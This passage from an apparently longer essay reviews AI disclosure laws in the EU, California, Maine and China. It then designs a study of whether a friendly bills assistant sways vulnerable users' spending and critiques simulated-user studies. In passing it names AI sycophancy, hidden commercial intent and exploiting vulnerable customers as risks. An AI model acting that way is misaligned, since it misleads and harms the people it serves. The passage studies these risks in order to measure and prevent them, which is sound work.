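| China, draft measures of December 2025 | Providers of AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | That the user is interacting with AI, with further reminders | Only if the agent interacts emotionally with users |

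The EU rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other deadlines in the AI Act but not this one. A grace period until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

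The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires that users be told they are dealing with a machine no later than the first interaction. This rules out the late disclosure that preserved sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The duty falls on the provider, and a hotel becomes a provider if it commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines list e-commerce, customer support and complaints among the uses that Article 50 covers. Calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough. The agent must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused, which could help a customer with dementia who has forgotten the opening notice. Companies cannot treat an agent's nature as obvious if the public, including children and older or disabled people, can use it. This seems reasonable even though nearly everyone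 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the AI, because a label is easy to add and helps the few people who would not recognise it.

The European Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases, but expects periodic reminders in riskier ones. Its examples include insurance, financial advice, complaints, vulnerable users and AI companions. The hotel's £40 cancellation cover might therefore call for a reminder. The list also includes emotional conversations with companions, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo urge the most caution.

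The guidelines add that an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for. Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing that the system is AI, so a court might not enforce this addition. A proper notice also does not make an otherwise illegal practice lawful, so an agent that has identified itself is still subject to the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability.

California's companion chatbot law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The text signed in October 2025, *Companion chatbots* (California State Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are interacting with AI. By default, they must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should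 take a break.

A bot that only handles customer service is exempt, even if it has a warm personality. The exemption is less clear for a general-purpose assistant, because it also has other uses. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* argues that the definition could also cover some website chatbots and virtual assistants.

The Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies directly to shops and hotels. It covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" used in trade with consumers, and makes a breach an unfair trade practice. Because the duty to disclose depends on whether a reasonable consumer might be misled, it is more likely to apply to a chatty agent with a human voice than to a terse text box. But a customer with dementia may believe she is talking to a person when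 a reasonable consumer would not. The EU guidelines take account of such customers, but Maine's law does not mention them.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for comment in December 2025, and the final terms may differ. The draft called for a prominent notice that the user is dealing with AI, with pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and when the user shows signs of dependence. It also called for a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules would probably not cover an agent that only takes bookings, but they might cover one that also consoles a grieving guest.

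Neither Article 50 nor the two American laws require an agent to disclose that it is trying to sell. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly fills this gap by treating hidden commercial intent as a misleading omission if the intent is not apparent from the context and the omission is likely to affect the customer's decision. A hotel's own agent might comply without a notice, since guests expect hotels to sell things. A general-purpose assistant that secretly earned commission on the same room would have a much weaker defence.

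## What user studies would need to measure

None of the experiments described so far tests all five premises of the argument for concern on the same people. The e-book experiments measured purchases but did not vary the agent's personality. The month-long trial compared friendly and reserved agents but did not involve any sales. Most studies of older adults had no younger group for comparison. Researchers could vary personality, measure purchases and compare age groups in one study, but it would have to be much larger than most existing studies.

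### A household-bills assistant

In a hypothetical study, researchers build an assistant that reads household bills, sends reminders, answers questions and offers a paid extra once a month. They use Rahman and Desai's Trait Modulation Keys to give it three levels of agreeableness.

| Agreeableness | Message |
|---|---|
| Low | "Gas bill: £84, due on the 14th. Don't forget it. Boiler cover costs £9 a month. Do you want it?" |
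| Medium | "Your gas bill is £84, due on the 14th. Boiler cover costs £9 a month. Do you want it?" |
| High | "Thanks for sending this, and I hope you're keeping warm! Your gas bill is £84, due on the 14th. Boiler cover costs £9 a month. Do you want it?" |

All three versions give the same facts and make the offer in the same words. Mathur and colleagues similarly had all four personalities of their voice assistant cite identical facts in each story. They also checked that other people could tell the personalities apart, and those people picked the more agreeable of two replies 97% of the time. The bills study needs a harder check, because high and medium agreeableness are closer together than high and low.

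The medium version is the main control. Mathur and colleagues compared a considerate assistant with a curt one and had no such control. It is needed because a very cold agent can have effects of its own. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 15.8% of people who had said goodbye to the coldest version said that doing so made them feel more negative towards it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions. A middle level also matters because moderately friendly agents had the strongest effects in that trial, which a study with only two extremes could miss.

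A control group should also get ordinary bills and a website with no assistant, to show whether having an assistant helps people pay on time. Every version of the assistant must correct customers' mistakes equally often, because a friendlier agent may also be more sycophantic.

The vulnerable group consists of older adults with mild memory problems. The comparison group is similar in age and income but has no memory problems, so differences between the groups are less likely to be due to age or income. Within each group, researchers randomly assign participants to a version.

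The researchers also randomly assign half the participants to keep the assistant for one month and half to keep it for six. Six months covers several billing cycles and gives the novelty time to fade. The researchers contact all participants again three and six months after they lose the assistant.

### A measure for each premise

| Premise | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Social response | Ratings of the assistant's traits | Noticing a friendly manner is not the same as responding to it |
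| Social response | Ratings of human-likeness | Different groups may understand the words differently |
| Undeserved trust | Share of right and wrong answers people accept | Test questions matter less to people than their own bills |
| Undeserved attachment | Distress when the assistant goes | People can be sad when any pleasant routine ends |
| Changed behaviour | Spending on extras, relative to budget | People may spend more carefully when researchers are watching |
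| Changed behaviour | Answers to unnecessary personal questions | A count treats a pet's name and a diagnosis alike |
| Harm | Regret after a full explanation | Embarrassed people may defend a bad purchase |
| Harm | Loneliness and human contact months later | Both have many other causes |

Researchers test the fifth premise, that some groups suffer more, by comparing how much the assistant's manner affects each of these outcomes in the two groups.

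Researchers often measure human-likeness with the Godspeed scales, a questionnaire first developed for robots. *CompanionSim* used four of its word pairs: fake or natural, machinelike or humanlike, unconscious or conscious, and artificial or lifelike. People can give an agent a high score on such a scale without believing it is conscious. After a month with a friendly agent, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, but only 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. The bills study should ask both how conscious the agent seems and whether participants believe it really is conscious or has feelings.

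Users also start at different levels on these scales. In *CompanionSim*, older people generally found chatbots more likeable and human-like than younger people did, but had less emotional trust in them. Scores can also be too close to the end of a scale to move much further, as the intelligence ratings were in Mathur and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers measure reliance by giving participants ten practice bills a month. The assistant answers a question about each one, correctly for seven bills and incorrectly for three, and participants earn £1 for every bill they settle correctly. Because the bills are for practice, the deliberate errors don't affect anyone's real gas supply. If participants accept more right answers and more wrong ones when the assistant has a warm manner, the warmth has made them more willing to agree. A smaller gap between the two acceptance rates would mean it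 has made them worse at telling good answers from bad.

A questionnaire could not replace this test. Kirk and colleagues' reliance score, for example, combined acting on the agent's advice with wanting to talk to it between sessions. Someone can follow good advice about a tariff without missing the agent, so the bills study would measure the two separately.

Studies that measure spending need a baseline as well as a budget, so the researchers ask participants what they would pay for each extra before introducing the assistant. A customer who valued boiler cover at £2 and then bought it for £9 may have made a mistake, but she may also have learned something useful about her boiler.

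To measure disclosure, every version of the agent asks the same few questions that the task does not require, such as who else lives in the house. Graders who do not know which version a participant used then rate how sensitive the answers are. Kirk and colleagues instead asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts. The average was 68 out of 100 across all versions, but this does not measure what they disclosed.

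After six months, the researchers explain how the assistant worked, offer a refund and let participants choose again from everything on sale or buy nothing. This avoids the flaw in the e-book experiments, where people could swap their book only for a dollar. Participants with memory problems may not remember buying the cover, so they need to see a record of the purchase before anyone asks whether they regret it.

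Distress, loneliness and social contact need separate questions, because someone could miss the assistant for a week and then ring her sister more often, which would be attachment without lasting harm. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness with an eight-item questionnaire and contact with a six-item scale of social connectedness. A short diary of visits and phone calls would add evidence of what people did.

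### How many people?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations, each of two equal groups then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.3, this gives

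2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 174

or about 350 people in total. That is enough to test whether a highly agreeable assistant affects people differently from a medium one, averaged over everybody.

The question about vulnerability is harder. Suppose the effect is 0.375 among people with memory problems and 0.225 in the comparison group. The average is still 0.3, and the difference between the groups is 0.15, half as large. To estimate that difference, researchers have to combine four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, which doubles the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, point out that half the effect with twice the standard error requires 16 times as many people:

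16 × 350 = 5,600

The next table applies the same arithmetic to studies of different sizes, assuming equal groups and one score per person.

| People in total | Smallest average effect detectable at 80% power | Smallest group difference detectable at 80% power | Chance of detecting a group difference of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 7% |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 1,400 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 29% |
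| 5,600 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 80% |

Many experiments on agents' personalities have between 140 and 300 participants. That can be enough to detect a medium-sized average effect, but a study of that size is only slightly more likely to detect the difference between older and younger users in this example than to find a difference when none exists. A nonsignificant result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the groups differ. A significant result would overstate the difference, because with 300 people only an estimate of at least 0.45 would be significant, which is three times the true difference.

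Even 5,600 people may be too few for the bills study. With three versions of the assistant, it would need six groups of 1,400, or 8,400 people. If a fifth drop out over six months, the researchers have to start with 10,500. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who began the conversations finished the month, but people with failing memories may find it harder to continue.

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations may also be optimistic. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect a treatment has when it works as intended, then dividing by four, because many people respond weakly and perhaps half not at all. By that rule, an average effect of 0.3 requires an effect of 1.2 in people who respond fully, which is a large effect to expect from a few kind words. The rule gives only a default guess, but a small pilot study would not give a better one. In one of their examples, a pilot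 with 200 patients estimates that a treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 12.

Deliberately recruiting people with memory problems greatly reduces the number of participants a study needs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that the precision of the comparison depends largely on the size of the smallest of the four groups. If researchers recruited from the general public and only 10% of participants had memory problems, they would need about 15,500 people instead of 5,600 for the same statistical power.

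They could also let each person use two versions in turn. If people's scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,400 people would be enough to detect the group difference of 0.15. This design suits the practice bills, where each month brings new questions, but is poor for measuring attachment, because someone who has grown fond of the first version may miss it while using the second.

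### Using company records

A company with a million customers could assign the three manners at random and collect far more data than any university study, including real purchases, cancellations and complaints. Outside researchers rarely get access to such records. According to *CompanionSim*, OpenAI and Anthropic have published broad trends in how people use their systems, but outsiders typically can't use the tools behind those analyses. Public collections of conversations contain mostly short exchanges, often from people testing what a chatbot will do.

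Records do not show who is lonely or who regrets a purchase, so they could not answer the question alone. A customer who never cancels boiler cover may value it or have forgotten it. Researchers could invite some customers to complete questionnaires and let their answers be linked to their records. The company would run the analysis on its own computers and release only group averages. Customers who agreed might be more trusting than those who refused, which would bring back some of the selection bias that the full records avoid.

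### Showing that a friendly manner does no harm

To support a company's claim that its friendly assistant is safe, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest harm that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. A study that finds no significant difference in customers' debts is not enough, because it may have been too small to detect one.

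Mathur and colleagues used such a test on perceived intelligence. The agreeable and disagreeable assistants differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, and the test ruled out a difference of 0.5. They acknowledge that smaller differences remain possible. Their test could not exclude a difference of 0.3, which many people would consider harmful if the outcome were debt.

A strict margin requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, when the true difference is zero, researchers need about 3,400 people across two groups. If the claim concerns people with memory problems, all of the participants must have memory problems.

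Studies also need a margin in pounds for financial losses. An average loss of £1 a month could come from one customer in a hundred losing £100 and the rest losing nothing. The bills study would therefore also compare how many people in each group spent more than, say, a tenth of their spare income on extras.

### Consent, stopping and exclusion

People with memory problems may be able to consent when the study begins and lose that ability before it ends. Researchers could ask them each month to explain in their own words what the study involves and how to leave it. The Mental Capacity Act permits research with people who cannot consent only if an approved committee agrees, the research concerns the condition that impairs them, and there is good reason to think that a study limited to people who can consent would be less effective. Researchers must also consult a carer or someone else suitable,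 and withdraw anyone who shows a wish to stop.

Informed consent can change the result. Participants should know from the start that the assistant makes mistakes and will try to sell them things, even if they do not know which version they have. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, fully disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. The bills study could therefore underestimate the effect of an assistant whose customers get no such warning. Hiding the sales purpose would give a more realistic result, but participants would not have agreed to the risk they were taking.

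A similar study of children, perhaps with a pocket-money app, would need a parent's permission and the child's assent, which is the child's own agreement to a study explained in terms they understand. Continuing to use the app does not count as assent, and a child who is fond of the assistant may not want to disappoint it by leaving. A researcher should ask the child directly, away from the app, and accept a refusal even if the parent wants to continue.

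Some procedures from Kirk and colleagues' trial are worth copying. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems. Participants also received weekly information and a long explanation at the end. These safeguards suit adults who can recognise and report a problem. Someone who has forgotten what she bought will not press the button, so the bills study needs people to check the accounts.

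A study also needs stopping rules, written before anyone joins. One rule might stop offers to anyone who has spent a tenth of their spare income on extras. Another might withdraw a version of the agent if an independent committee finds clearly more harm with it than with the others. Checking the data five times, with a 5% test each time, raises the overall risk of a false alarm to about 14%, so the committee has to require stronger evidence at each check. A spending limit is justified even though it prevents researchers from measuring how much participants would have lost without it.

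Removing the assistant could cause the distress that the study is meant to measure. Researchers should tell participants the end date in advance, and could offer everyone the medium version after the last follow-up. Offering it earlier would spoil the comparison, but anyone in serious distress should be able to have the assistant back sooner.

Excluding the most vulnerable people is the easiest way to avoid these problems, and studies often do so unintentionally. Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks before the trial. Mathur and colleagues accepted only online research panel members with a 98% approval rate for earlier work. Such rules improve the data but probably remove many people with poor memory or severe depression.

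Suppose that a friendly manner has an effect of 0.6 standard deviations on the most impaired fifth of the vulnerable group and 0.2 on the rest. The true average for the group is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

A study that excludes the most impaired fifth would report an effect of 0.2 and miss the people with the largest effect. Researchers could include more of these people by visiting them at home and using shorter tasks. They should still exclude some, such as people in a manic episode, because findings about boiler cover would not justify the risk to them.

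### Simulated patients

Some researchers avoid the ethical problems by having language models play the vulnerable users. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o play three patients with depression, three with delusions and three with psychosis. Each simulated patient had eight conversations with each of four popular Character.AI characters, in two conversational styles, and completed a psychiatric questionnaire before and after each conversation.

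Qiu and colleagues counted any rise in the symptom score as deterioration. By that standard, depression worsened in 34% of conversations in one style and 45% in the other, and delusions worsened in more than 90% in both. The worst result for depression came from the character Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive. In one style, every conversation with him raised the depression score, but only 29% raised it by the five points that clinicians consider meaningful.

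These percentages do not estimate the risk to real patients. The depression questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, and a ten-exchange conversation cannot change how someone felt during that time. GPT-4o had access to the conversation when it completed the second questionnaire, so a gloomy conversation could raise the score without any equivalent of a worsening illness. There was also no neutral agent for comparison. The conversations began with topics chosen to suit the patient's condition, and simulated patients might have scored worse after discussing those topics with anyone. The four characters included a demon and a sadistic villain, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a cheerful assistant that helps people pay bills.

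The method is more useful for finding bad replies and testing repairs. Qiu and colleagues added software that reviewed the conversation every three exchanges and advised the character how to respond. In the two riskiest settings they chose, this eliminated the rises of five points or more. A company could run such tests on every new version of its assistant at little cost and without upsetting anyone, but it would still not know whether real patients benefited.

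### Simulated children over a month

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 432 relationships between users and AI companions, each lasting 30 days. Language models played users aged 3 to 29 with low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability, whose emotions and memories changed from day to day. These simulated users talked to six AI models, each presented as a companion product suited to the user's age. Another model scored the companions' replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

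There is a good ethical case for simulating users, since nobody should expose a real four-year-old to a possibly harmful companion for a month to see what happens. The simulation also suggested a weakness worth checking. Some models replied less safely to moderately vulnerable users than to highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs do not.

The main conclusion, that short tests overestimate safety, is less well supported. Shen and colleagues tracked the share of relationships whose average score was at least as high as on their first day. This share starts at 100% by definition. If scores varied from day to day without getting worse overall, it would still fall towards roughly half, because about half of the relationships would have started on a better day than usual. By day 30 it averaged 47% across the six models. Some companions may have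 become less safe, but the average score for each day would be better evidence.

The comparison between ages has a similar problem, because GPT-4o played the youngest and oldest users while two other models played the age groups in between. Any difference between ages could therefore be due to the models. Three experts scored 100 episodes and largely agreed with the automated scores (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring of the companions' replies, but it doesn't show that the simulated children behave like real ones or how the replies would affect a real child.

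### Judging other people's conversations

*CompanionSim* used real people as observers rather than as users of the chatbot. A language model wrote both sides of 2,240 short conversations in which the chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours, such as claiming emotions, calling the user "my darling" or, as a control, no special behaviour. In two studies, 628 Americans and 3,646 people in four countries read some of the conversations and rated the chatbot.

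On average, companion-like behaviour slightly reduced how much people liked and trusted the chatbot. In the American study, it also reduced older readers' ratings of human-likeness more than younger readers'. This comparison directly tests whether the effect varies with age, and it doesn't support the idea that older people are especially easily charmed.

But these readers saw endearments such as "my darling" in a stranger's conversation, and people may welcome endearments in their own conversations that seem ridiculous in someone else's. Kirk and colleagues' participants, who talked to the agents themselves, liked the friendlier versions more. The two projects also used different behaviours, so reading rather than taking part may not explain the whole contrast. *CompanionSim* acknowledges that its method limits what it can conclude about direct users.

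Readers rated the simulated conversations as slightly more natural than 70 real ones. This supports the simulation less than it seems to, because 39 of the real conversations were Replika chats posted on an online forum, and people tend to post unusual exchanges. Observer studies are still a quick way to find wording that offends or confuses people, but they cannot measure spending, attachment or regret, because readers aren't spending their own money or at risk of losing an assistant they use.

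Researchers could first test the bills assistant on simulated customers with poor memories, to see whether any version sells the same cover twice or agrees that an unpaid bill has been paid. Observers could then check that the three manners sound different and that none is insulting. The researchers could correct any faults before a person with memory problems used the assistant, and keep the expensive six-month trial for questions that need real customers.
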